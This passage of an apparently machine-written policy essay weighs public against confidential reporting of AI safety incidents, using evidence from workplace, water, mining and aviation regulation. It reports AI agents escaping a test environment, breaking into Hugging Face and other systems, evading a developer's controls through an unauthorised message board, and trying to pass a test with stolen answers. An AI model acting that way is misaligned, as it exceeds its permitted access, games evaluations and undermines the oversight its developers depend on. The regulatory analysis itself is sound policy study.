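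These summaries may not contain much. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no breakout had clearly met the reporting threshold. Anonymity may also be hard to preserve, because so few companies build models of this kind. If a summary mentioned a single incident in which an agent escaped during a cybersecurity test, many readers would have a good idea which company was responsible.

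The public learns more about what developers promise than about what goes wrong. Under SB 53, companies with more than $500 million in revenue must publish how they assess dangers such as a model escaping human control or helping to develop biological weapons. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, CNA reported. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes some of their promises legally binding.

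Suppose the developer in the opening example had included its promised laboratory test in that framework. Releasing the model nine days before the laboratory finished would then break California law. But it would not be a critical safety incident, so the developer would not have to report it. Outsiders could find the breach only if they knew both when the model was released and when the laboratory finished.

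New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident. Neither law was in effect when the 2026 break-ins became public. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what officials can do with developers' assessments of the models they use internally. These assessments may contain early signs of danger, but they are of little use if an Illinois agency can't share them with federal national security officials.

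### Federal rules in the US

No US federal law generally requires an AI developer to tell the public or a regulator when its model behaves dangerously, though a member of Congress has proposed one, according to CNA. For now, a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the incident exposes personal data, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a rule for a particular industry.

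The main federal rule that produces public reports comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning it matters to investors. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company. Unlike an incident report in California or the EU, this filing is public from the start.

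The rule suits escaped agents poorly. It did not apply to OpenAI in July 2026 because OpenAI was private. Google's parent, Alphabet, is listed, but it could reasonably conclude that a break-in at three other companies would have little effect on its own finances. The SEC's definition also concerns threats to the reporting company's own systems and data, so a listed victim would be more likely to have to file than the developer whose agent attacked it.

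The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could act if a developer misrepresented the safety of its systems, for example by concealing a known weakness. This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say in public, but it doesn't require them to report every incident. A company can presumably also reduce its risk of making a false claim by saying less about safety.

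### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

Under the state laws, the answer depends on whether the break-in fits one of four categories of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the break-in caused none of these.

The fourth category requires no injury or damage, but the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

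Arnold and Llerena considered whether each condition was met. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which might count as deception, but they might also have been using every available means to finish the task without trying to hide anything. The condition about the test's purpose was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The risk of catastrophe was the hardest to establish, because the damage was limited and fell far short of mass injury.

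Their article appeared in July, before the detailed reports. The agents' unauthorised message board is further evidence that they evaded OpenAI's controls, but it wasn't necessarily deceptive, and it does little to show whether they posed a catastrophic risk. California officials concluded that the incident fell below the threshold. Anthropic's first three break-ins seem even less likely to meet the definition, because its models used an internet connection that had been left open by mistake.

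Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it. Reports are meant to give the authorities the facts they need for such an investigation, but a rule that makes reporting depend on the answer often requires the investigation to come first. It also makes it easy for a company that would rather not report to argue that it doesn't have to.

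The EU's definition of a serious incident covers incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) observes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. For instance, Hugging Face's servers might count as property, but it is unclear how much damage would make the harm serious. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the attack. They add that the Commission has included cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance.

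The Code of Practice provides a stronger basis for a duty to report. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and OpenAI has signed it. Staying silent might therefore have broken OpenAI's public commitment, whether or not it broke the Act.

The second dispute is over models still in testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have warned that the current rules don't cover this phase. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected this and defended the Commission's view that a loss of control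 affecting the EU market is enough for the rules to apply.

Regnier's reading makes sense as policy, since a stolen password is equally useful to an agent in testing and to one on sale. But it makes the exemption depend on how a test turns out, so a developer wouldn't know when the test began whether the Act applied. OpenAI described only one of the two models behind the attack as unreleased, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident. A court may eventually have to decide what the exemption covers.

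It is unclear whether OpenAI's notification to the AI Office was a formal incident report. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes the early contacts as voluntary briefings. The distinction matters because Article 101 expressly provides for fines for incomplete answers to formal requests, but has no equivalent provision for gaps in voluntary briefings.

A second OpenAI report shows how little the public may learn even when a developer files one. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about its agents' takeover of a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Commission did not disclose when the report arrived or which provision it came under. The public therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had reported without undue delay. Hennis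 doubts that the episode met the Act's definition of a serious incident, and suggests that OpenAI filed anyway because it had just admitted that its disclosure practices needed to expand. If he is right, the public attention OpenAI was already under influenced its decision to file more than the legal threshold did.

### Gaps in the reporting laws

GovAI concludes that current laws do not reliably ensure that developers report serious incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them. OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face incident, but even EU law does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with the rest of the industry.

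GovAI would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would cover the break-ins of 2026 regardless of whether a model had been deceptive or a test counted as real-world use. Serious cases would also require an independent investigation, and developers would have to plan how to fix the failures and show that they had carried out those plans. GovAI also wants to test safe harbours, which would reduce penalties for firms that report early and candidly.

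Two of its other proposals would make failures easier to discover. The first is to attribute agents to their developers more reliably, which would have let Hugging Face name OpenAI from the start. The second is to require developers to preserve certain data. Anthropic could not have found its January break-in if it had deleted the old records.

More reporting would also create more work for the authorities. The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei considers this far too few for the risks involved.

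GovAI mainly recommends ways to get information to authorities, investigators and other developers. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and inform the public where appropriate. They recognise that publishing details can expose trade secrets or help attackers, but argue that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face attack. Those experts relied on what Hugging Face and OpenAI had chosen to publish, because no reporting law had made any information available to them.

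## The case for publicity: deterrence and public scrutiny

Under AI laws, most incident reports go to officials, and very little of their content reaches the public. Supporters of publicity think this wastes the information. They often quote Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1913 that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants". Johnson (2022), an economist at Duke University, opened a talk called *Regulation by Shaming* with that line, then described what happened when a US regulator acted on the idea.

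The case for publicity rests on four separate claims. Publicity adds to the penalty, because a firm that breaks a rule can lose customers, investors and staff on top of paying the fine. It warns other firms of what may happen to them. It lets users and researchers protect themselves. It also lets the public check whether the regulator is doing its job. Any of these claims can be true even if the others are false. For example, a published fine that deters nobody still shows that the regulator acted, and a warning can protect users even if the developer changes nothing.

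### When publicity changes a firm's decision

A firm that would gain B from breaking a rule has a financial reason to obey it when

B < q(F + L)

where q is the chance of detection, F is the fine and L is the reputational loss, meaning the custom, investment, staff or trust that the firm loses once the failure becomes public.

Suppose a developer would gain 60 by skipping a safety test and has a 30% chance of being caught. If the fine is 100, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so skipping the test is profitable. If the discovery also becomes public and the firm loses 200 in business, the expected penalty rises to 0.3 × 300 = 90, which exceeds the gain. Publicity has removed the incentive to skip the test without a higher fine or more inspections. In this example, any reputational loss above 100 would have been enough.

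The table keeps the gain at 60 and varies everything else.

| Situation | q | F | L | q(F + L) | Does breaking the rule still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, no publicity | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| Fine and publicity | 0.3 | 100 | 200 | 90 | No |
| Fine and publicity, but detection is half as likely | 0.15 | 100 | 200 | 45 | Yes |
| Publicity, but the authority can't collect the fine | 0.3 | 0 | 200 | 60 | The firm breaks even |
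| The authority can't collect, and the firm has little reputation to lose | 0.3 | 0 | 20 | 6 | Yes |

Publicity is most useful where fines are small. Even the smallest company with publication duties under California's SB 53 takes in nearly $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation is less than a day's revenue. A developer that gained nine days of sales by releasing a model before its promised laboratory test was finished could easily afford the fine. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or about eleven days' worth, so publicity adds less there.

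The third row of the table shows the main weakness of the argument. A developer loses reputation only if somebody discovers the failure, so publicity deters least where only the developer knows about it. The formula also treats q as fixed, but q falls if fear of exposure makes firms stop reporting their own failures. Supporters of confidentiality base their argument on that possibility.

### How press releases affected neighbouring workplaces

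Some of the most careful evidence that publicity warns other firms comes from American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces workplace safety rules, but in 2016 it and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces that had to follow them. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The releases named the employer, described the hazards and went to local newspapers and trade magazines. David Michaels, then OSHA's director, called this "regulation by shaming". OSHA still issues such releases, including one from August about a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer that faces $496,000 in proposed fines for exposing workers to silica (*News Releases*, 2026).

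Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, the article behind the talk, treated whether a fine fell just above or just below the cutoff as close to random. A factory OSHA fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one it fined $39,000, but the first was much more likely to appear in a press release. Johnson compared workplaces within 5 kilometres of factories just above the cutoff with those near factories just below it, looking only at workplaces in the same sector as the fined factory. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers could hardly have aimed to stay just below it, and the penalties showed no sign of bunching there.

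Later inspections found about 0.45 fewer violations at workplaces near an employer just above the cutoff than at those near an employer just below it. This understates the effect of a press release, because OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 26 percentage points. Johnson therefore divided 0.45 by 0.26 and estimated that a release led to about 1.7 fewer violations, a 73% fall from the average of 2.4 at workplaces near an employer just below the cutoff.

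Serious accidents also fell. Over the following three years, groups of workplaces near an employer above the cutoff had 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is much less certain than the one for violations. It is still important because an employer can clean up a workplace before an inspection more easily than it can hide a death.

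The published article estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more. The draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, while the 2022 slides report improvements up to 50 kilometres away, which probably explains much of the difference. By either estimate, one release achieved as much as many inspections, but the larger number depends on how far the effect spreads.

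Johnson found no improvement among workplaces in other sectors, however close they were, or among workplaces in areas where unions were weak. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the article, explains the union finding by saying that bad publicity strengthens workers' position in negotiations only if they already have some bargaining power. Where employers did improve, they did so at least as much on rules that the press release had not mentioned, which counts against the alternative explanation that they simply learned from the newspaper which rules OSHA was enforcing.

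The effect on the shamed employer is less certain. Johnson's estimates suggest a large improvement, but they rest on few repeat inspections of the same site, and he calls the result suggestive. So the study is better evidence that publicity deters other firms than that it reforms the firm named.

These results apply to AI only in part. Many managers of small factories know little about OSHA until they read about enforcement against a neighbour. The few companies that build the most advanced models all heard about the Hugging Face break-in at once, and would have learned little from a regulator's press release. But a release about a failure that had stayed private, such as a missed test, could be news to every competitor.

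The union finding raises the question of who would put pressure on an AI developer. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can find other jobs, so they may have more bargaining power than most factory workers. But factory workers demand safer machines because unsafe ones injure them, whereas a developer's staff suffer little more than embarrassment when its AI agent breaks into another company's servers. Some will still care a great deal, but nobody has measured whether their concern gives them as much influence as factory workers have.

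### How press releases produce tips

Publicity can also raise the chance of detection. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) studied the same OSHA releases and found that employee tips rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry. Employees who read that OSHA has punished another employer learn that the agency acts on complaints, and some learn for the first time that they can complain.

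Heese and Leonelli studied 554 press releases issued between 2003 and 2023, comparing counties where OSHA had publicised a violation with counties in the same state where the penalty was too small for a release. According to their working draft, each release brought in less than one extra tip on average, or about 460 in total. But they estimate that those tips led to 205 additional inspections in the six months after the releases, and that inspectors found 914 more violations.

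In the deterrence condition, publicity raises both L and q. If the chance of detection in the worked example rose from 30% to 35%, the expected penalty would rise from 90 to 105. The gain is modest, but it partly answers the complaint that publicity can't help with failures that only insiders know about. An engineer at an AI developer knows whether a laboratory finished its test before the release date. The AI Office already has a secure inbox for insiders, and a published case in which a tip from one led to a fine would show them that using it is worthwhile.

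The draft also supports the objection that public attention fades. The increase in tips disappeared after about six months. It appeared only when a news outlet had covered the press release, and it was concentrated in states with high rates of union membership, where employees presumably feared retaliation less. If the AI Office posted a notice on its website and no news outlet covered it, the notice would probably have little effect. AI failures currently attract plenty of coverage, but this may not last if they become routine.

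Johnson's results are more encouraging about how long the effects last, because violations were still lower three years after the penalty. Employers may have repaired machines or changed procedures, and such changes remain after readers have forgotten the story. An AI developer that installs monitoring after a scandal may also keep it, though switching off a monitor is easier than removing a guardrail from a machine.

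### Drinking water and the quality of the figures

Regular disclosure might keep attention from fading. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to tell their customers each year about any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail them the report, while smaller ones have lighter duties.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008, *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, comparing large suppliers that had to mail reports with smaller ones that did not, before and after the rule took effect. Mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. According to their later commentary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, the more serious health violations fell by 40% to 57%. The large suppliers had previously broken a standard about once every two years, so these are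 large percentage reductions in a fairly small number of violations.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the study with national data up to 2001. They matched suppliers that faced stricter disclosure duties with similar suppliers that did not, and found that disclosure reduced health violations by around 33%. The reduction lasted at least four years, the longest period they could observe. The replication is useful because a result from one state may reflect something peculiar to that state.

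The two studies disagree about which part of the rule led suppliers to improve. In Massachusetts, the suppliers that improved were those that had to mail the report to every household. Nationally, the additional effect of mailing it or putting it online was not robust, and Baker and colleagues concluded that disclosure itself mattered rather than the method. Customers' income, ethnicity and politics made no detectable difference. This is odd if suppliers were responding to public pressure, because some communities would presumably complain more effectively than others.

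Bennear and Olmstead originally thought that suppliers feared a political response from their customers, most of whom can't switch because a water supplier is a local monopoly. By 2023, they and Baker thought it more likely that suppliers had learned something about their own operations by preparing the report. If so, a confidential report to a regulator might have worked just as well, and in the argument about AI, the water studies would support compulsory reporting more than publicity.

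The earlier commentary offers a good reply to this. Before the rule took effect, the suppliers already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state. Compiling the same facts for customers should have taught them little, so it is hard to see why violations fell unless it mattered that customers would see the results. But managers may still have learned from the customer report, because they sometimes ignore a file that one department sends to the state and read a report that goes out under the company's name. None of the researchers could observe what happened inside the suppliers, so the question remains open.

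Another objection is that firms may improve their measured results without improving safety. Bennear and colleagues (2009), in *Sampling Out*, found this among Massachusetts water suppliers. Under the rule on coliform bacteria, larger suppliers broke the standard if more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive. A supplier with two positive samples out of 38 was over the limit, at 5.3%. Three more clean samples would bring the rate down to 4.9% and remove the violation, although the water was the same. The suppliers with the most to gain from extra samples were the most likely to take them, and without this behaviour the state would have recorded a significant number of additional violations.

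The researchers studied extra sampling from 1993 to 2003, including several years before customers received any reports, so publicity can't be the whole cause. But publicity gives suppliers another reason to take extra samples. Suppliers could also manipulate their results by adding more disinfectant, which kills the bacteria that customers worry about most but creates chemical by-products that may cause cancer. This would reduce bacterial violations at the risk of by-product violations. Baker and colleagues tested for this nationally and found no sign of it. They could not test for extra sampling, because the necessary records were on paper at more than 46,000 suppliers.

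AI developers have more freedom than water suppliers to choose what they measure. A developer that must publish the number of times its agents left their permitted environment could define that environment broadly, or run fewer of the tests in which agents tend to escape. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four break-ins, so a company that wanted a lower count could stop searching early. Publishing how thoroughly the developer searched, along with what it found, would help reveal this, though outside checks would help more.

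### Mine-safety records and tests of AI systems

Publicity can have an effect even when the facts are already public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the US securities regulator to include their safety records, which were already publicly available, in their financial reports. Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared these owners' mines with other mines and found that the requirement reduced safety citations and injuries.

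Output per worker also fell, which suggests that the mines made real and costly changes. Share prices and investment funds' holdings suggest that investors had become more aware of safety. For AI, this means a failure described in a technical post on a developer's website may have little influence until somebody shows it to people who can act on it. How much investors would then punish the developer is a separate question.

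The mine rule dealt with records of past events, whereas the risk sections of company filings, where most listed companies discuss AI, mainly describe what might happen. Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 1% of the AI incidents they examined led the company to add details of the incident to its description of the risk. They also cite research on cybersecurity, where a company's disclosed risks once helped predict later breaches. This connection weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. A developer that warns every year that its agents could behave unexpectedly tells readers almost nothing, so a publicity rule needs to require developers to disclose events, dates and numbers.

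One early example of public naming followed by improvement in AI involves face-analysis software. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) studied an independent audit that had published how much more often the products made mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Allmendinger and colleagues report that the providers narrowed these gaps afterwards. The case has an advantage over most others in this debate because outsiders had measured the fault themselves and could measure it again, rather than rely on a company's promise to do better.

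The audit needed only the ability to run the software on photographs, and the companies could respond by improving the product. Many safety failures lack these features. Testing the same software again would not reveal whether a company had released it before finishing a promised safety check, or whether a team had ignored warnings for six weeks. To learn of such failures, the public depends on records that only the developer or an authority holds.

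Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe how disclosure rules can fail when outsiders can't check what developers disclose. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to publish general summaries of their training data. Developers can state in a summary that the data include personal information, but a person who wants to know whether a particular web page was used would need to search the data itself. Querying the finished model isn't enough, since a model can learn from a document without repeating it, and querying can't show whether the developer obtained consent.

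Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in policies that require disclosure about training data. The law may require information that doesn't serve its stated purpose, the authorities may fail to check whether the information is accurate, and even accurate disclosure may change neither the developer's practices nor the public's understanding. A rule on publishing safety failures could fail in the same ways. It might require the number of incidents when users need to know which product was affected. Perhaps nobody would check that number, or it would be accurate but nobody with influence over the developer would care.

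### Letting people protect themselves

Publicity can protect people even if the developer doesn't care about its reputation. A company that learns an AI agent has stolen its passwords can change them, whatever the developer does next. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that households buy more bottled water after bacterial and other drinking-water violations, so at least some people act on warnings.

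People can act on a warning only if it arrives in time. The first American water reports came out in 1999 and covered violations from 1998, much too late for anyone deciding whether to drink the water. Their value was in pressing suppliers to improve. A separate rule, meant for urgent protection, required most suppliers to notify residents within 30 days if too many of a month's samples contained coliform bacteria. Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions* explains that since 2016 the federal government has not required this notice as long as signs of faecal contamination stay below set levels and the supplier finds and fixes the problem.

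Annual reports also have to be good enough to use. The Transparency Policy Project, which reviews disclosure schemes, complains that the water reports improved little over the years in scope, quality or use, despite advice from experts. California's annual summaries of AI incidents could have a similar problem. If a summary appears months after an incident and leaves out the developer's name, a hospital can't use it to work out which scheduling agent to switch off.

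Supporters of confidentiality can accept much of this. Victims of a break-in need to know about it, but a private message is enough and usually faster than a press release. If OpenAI had written to the Australian government in August, the government could have checked its Medicare portal then without any public disclosure. So when a developer knows whom it has harmed, the need to protect victims supports a duty to notify them but does little to justify informing the public.

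Publicity is necessary when the developer can't identify the people at risk. If a company discovers that a model it released for anyone to download gives dangerous instructions to users with a certain illness, it can reach those users only by telling the public, because it has no list of who is running the model. Researchers have a similar claim to be told, because nobody can predict which of them will find the cause or notice the same flaw in another product. Attackers may read the announcement too, but a developer can reduce that risk by first announcing which product is unsafe and publishing the technical details after a repair is available.

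### Clearview AI and companies with little reputation to lose

Clearview AI collected pictures of people's faces from the internet and sold law enforcement access to the resulting database. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, decided that this broke EU privacy law, fined the company €20 million and ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Italy. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in 2025 that more than two years later the Garante had not collected the fine and Clearview had not deleted the data.

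Guido Scorza, a Garante commissioner, said it was as if the enforcement had never happened. He said Clearview had "disappeared" and had never responded to the authority's notices. Italy had no international agreement under which it could enforce its decision against an American company.

Anyone could read about the decision, but it changed very little. The deterrence condition helps to explain why. A fine that an authority can't collect adds nothing to the expected penalty, so only reputational loss could deter Clearview, and its customers were unlikely to impose it. The Garante objected to the collection of faces without permission, but police forces buy such a database because it contains so many faces. Publicity about the offence may have worked as an advertisement. The people in the photographs had good reason to be angry, but they had never been customers, so they had no business to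 withdraw.

Timing also mattered, because by the time the Garante demanded deletion, Clearview had already suffered whatever embarrassment the case would cause. Deleting the data would have removed part of its product and won back few customers. An authority has more influence while the firm still has something to lose, for example when the authority can later announce whether the firm has obeyed.

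The failure of publicity against Clearview is a better guide to companies that sell to a few specialised buyers, or that have no staff or property within the authority's reach, than to AI companies in general. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have many customers in Europe, so they have reason to pay their fines and protect their reputations there. They also compete for employees. Against companies like Clearview, an authority needs measures that work without the company's cooperation. The Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Italy after an initial investigation, although Scorza said the authority could do little more once the company claimed that EU privacy law did not apply to it.

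The threat of reputational damage can also be too weak to deter a very popular company. If its model is much better than its rivals' models, customers may disapprove of a safety failure but still renew their subscriptions. Large companies have more reputation to lose than Clearview, but publicity about a failure won't necessarily make them lose it.

### Checking the regulator

Publicity also lets people scrutinise the authority itself, which would be useful even if no firm changed its behaviour. An authority that works in secret can be slow, timid or unfair without anybody noticing. It may treat a company leniently because its government wants to attract that company, or avoid a case because it lacks the staff to fight the company's lawyers. The AI Office has few staff for a very large task, so some cases will probably go unexamined, and the public has an interest in knowing how the office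 chooses which ones to examine.

To judge an authority, outsiders need to know when it learned of each failure, whether it opened an investigation, how long the investigation took, what the authority decided and whether the firm obeyed. They rarely need the firm's trade secrets. In the German wiki case, no one could check whether OpenAI had reported late because one date was missing.

Journalists can use such facts to check a regulator's work, as they did in Ireland. Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission one of the most important privacy regulators in Europe. According to IAPP, the *Irish Independent* found in 2024 that the commission had collected only a small fraction of the fines it had imposed over the previous five years. This doesn't prove that the regulator was negligent, because companies can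 delay payment by challenging a decision in court. But readers who had seen only the announcements would have thought much too highly of its work. Journalists would find it harder to make the same count for AI, since the AI Act does not require the European Commission to publish its fines.

Audits of the American water system exposed a failure by regulators. Baker and colleagues describe how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that states correctly reported 76% of health violations to the federal government but only about 16% of failures to monitor or report. If a water supplier neglected its testing, the national database would therefore most likely have no record of it. The federal regulator had set a target for complete and accurate reporting of health violations but not of monitoring failures.

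The audit also suggests that checking the regulator doesn't always require every case to be public, because an official auditor can inspect confidential files and publish only its conclusions. But somebody has to appoint the auditor, give it access and act on its findings, and a government embarrassed by its regulator may do none of these. If the records are open, journalists and academics can check the regulator without being appointed or given special access.

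Publicity can also distort a regulator's choices. A regulator that knows the press is watching may pursue famous companies and dramatic incidents over dangerous failures that attract less attention. It may also announce large fines that courts later reduce. Publishing the cases it declined to pursue, with reasons, would make these distortions easier to detect, but it would also expose firms that may have done nothing wrong.

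Academic research is another form of scrutiny, and it depends on open records. Johnson downloaded OSHA's inspection results from its website. By comparing them with the agency's archive of press releases, he also found that OSHA often failed to follow its own publicity rule, and that two of its regions appeared not to follow it at all. Heese and Leonelli obtained more than a million workplace tips through freedom of information requests, and Baker and colleagues obtained the national water data the same way.

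Nobody could do a similar study with California's confidential incident reports, and the anonymised annual summaries will not show whether a company had fewer incidents after a rival's failure became public. AI also has no counterpart to OSHA's planned inspections, which let Johnson measure safety at workplaces that had reported nothing. Without an independent check like this, a fall in reported AI incidents after a scandal could mean that developers had become more careful or that they had stopped reporting.

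## The case for confidentiality: reporting without fear of exposure

A developer often learns of a failure before anyone else does, and an authority with few staff depends on the developer to report it. If reports to the authority also become public, developers have more to lose by reporting and report less. Supporters of confidentiality would therefore take a fall in reported incidents after a scandal as a sign that developers were withholding reports.

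The events of 2026 partly support this reasoning. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI, but Hugging Face caught its intruder on its own. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology. The case for confidentiality is therefore strongest for failures that stay inside the company, such as the late laboratory test.

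Confidentiality can mean keeping a report from the public, from competitors, or from people who might sue. Authorities often combine it with a lower fine, which is a different incentive. Much of the evidence doesn't separate the effects of these protections and incentives, so a study that seems to support secrecy may instead support leniency or protection from lawsuits.

### When a firm reports its own failure

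A firm that has discovered its own failure has a financial reason to report it when

Fᵣ + Lᵣ < q(F + L)

where Fᵣ is the fine after a report and Lᵣ is the reputational loss after a report. The right-hand side is the expected penalty from the deterrence condition, which is now the expected cost of silence.

With the earlier figures of q = 0.3, F = 100 and L = 200, silence costs the firm 90. Suppose the authority cuts the fine to 20 for firms that report but publishes every report. Reporting then costs 20 + 200 = 220, so the firm stays silent. It would stay silent even if the authority cancelled the fine, because the publicity alone costs 200. If the authority keeps the report confidential, reporting costs only the reduced fine of 20, so the firm reports.

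| What the authority offers | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report, fine cut to 20 | 220 | 90 | Stays silent |
| Public report, no fine | 200 | 90 | Stays silent |
| Confidential report, fine cut to 20 | 20 | 90 | Reports |
| Public report, fine cut to 20, but q is 0.8 | 220 | 240 | Reports |
| Confidential report, fine cut to 20, but victims can obtain the report and win 150 in damages | 170 | 135 | Stays silent |

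Better detection can replace confidentiality as an incentive to report. If the chance of detection (q) is 0.8, silence costs a developer 240 on average, more than even a public report. With these figures, a public report costs less than silence once the chance of detection exceeds about 73%, and a confidential report does once it exceeds about 7%. Confidentiality therefore makes the most difference for failures that outsiders would probably miss.

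The example assumes that confessing damages a firm's reputation as much as being caught. Confessing may do less damage, since customers may give the firm credit for honesty. But at q = 0.3, the reputational loss from confessing would have to fall from 200 to below 70 before the firm lost less by reporting publicly than by staying silent.

The last row of the table shows that fear of liability can keep a firm from reporting a failure even if the press would never learn of it. If victims would win 150 in damages whenever they learned of the failure, staying silent would cost the firm 0.3 × 450 = 135 on average. Reporting would cost it 20 + 150 = 170 if a court could make it hand over the report. To persuade this firm to report, the authority would have to keep the report from claimants as well as from journalists.

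The condition also assumes that the firm has looked for failures and kept records of what it found. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately document less if they fear the documents will be used against them in court. A developer that deletes its agents' logs every week will have fewer failures to report and may sincerely believe it has none.

### How cheap confession weakens deterrence

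Confidential reporting can weaken deterrence if the penalty after a confession is low enough to make the violation worthwhile. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of 90 deterred a developer from gaining 60 by skipping a safety test. If the developer can skip the test, confess in confidence and pay 20, it comes out 40 ahead. The authority then learns about skipped tests, but developers skip more of them.

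A fine of between 60 and 90 for firms that confess would avoid the problem in this example, because the developer would lose by skipping the test but would still prefer confession to silence. But an authority rarely knows how much a firm gained. The problem is smaller for accidents. An engineer who leaves an internet connection open by mistake gains nothing, so a lenient response gives nobody a reason to repeat the mistake, though it may give the company less reason to pay for a second check.

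*Allowing companies limited privilege for self reporting emission* (Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, 2013) summarises a study of manufacturers. Reducing penalties for firms that audited themselves and reported violations lowered both pollution and the number of inspections, while granting full immunity generally raised both. The study concerned leniency, not secrecy, but confidentiality could have the same effect as full immunity by removing most of the consequences a firm would otherwise face.

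### Confidential reporting in aviation

The best-known confidential reporting system is in American aviation. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, chose NASA to run the system because NASA has no power to punish anyone in it. NASA removes details that would identify the people involved. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, with exceptions for cases such as accidents and crimes.

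According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than 2 million reports and has revealed hazards that other sources had missed. They attribute its success partly to these protections and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design.

Two million reports show that people are willing to use the system, but not how many would have reported without confidentiality or how much safer the system has made flying. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) cites a 2004 finding by federal auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating the system.

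The railways' version of the system suggests that confidentiality isn't enough. The Federal Railroad Administration set up the Confidential Close Call Reporting System and, as with the original, had NASA run it. Only 23 of the country's 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. The companies apparently wanted evidence that reporting would achieve something, as well as protection from its consequences.

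Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. AI developers compete over technical details that a useful report might have to include. The FAA runs its voluntary Aviation Safety Action Program in partnership with labour unions, which hardly exist at AI developers. The FAA also cooperates closely with the industry, and similar cooperation in AI could lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise.

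Another difference is that the NASA system mainly protects individuals. A pilot who reports her own mistake may worry about her licence, and NASA can hide her identity among thousands of other pilots. A developer worries about its customers and investors, and has only a few competitors to hide among. The closest equivalent in AI would be a neutral body that took reports from individual engineers.

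AI developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum share information confidentially and may use what they learn from one another only for purposes related to safety and security. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures. It also warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It doesn't list public embarrassment, though that could also put a company at a competitive disadvantage by driving customers to its rivals.

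### Whether firms that confess improve

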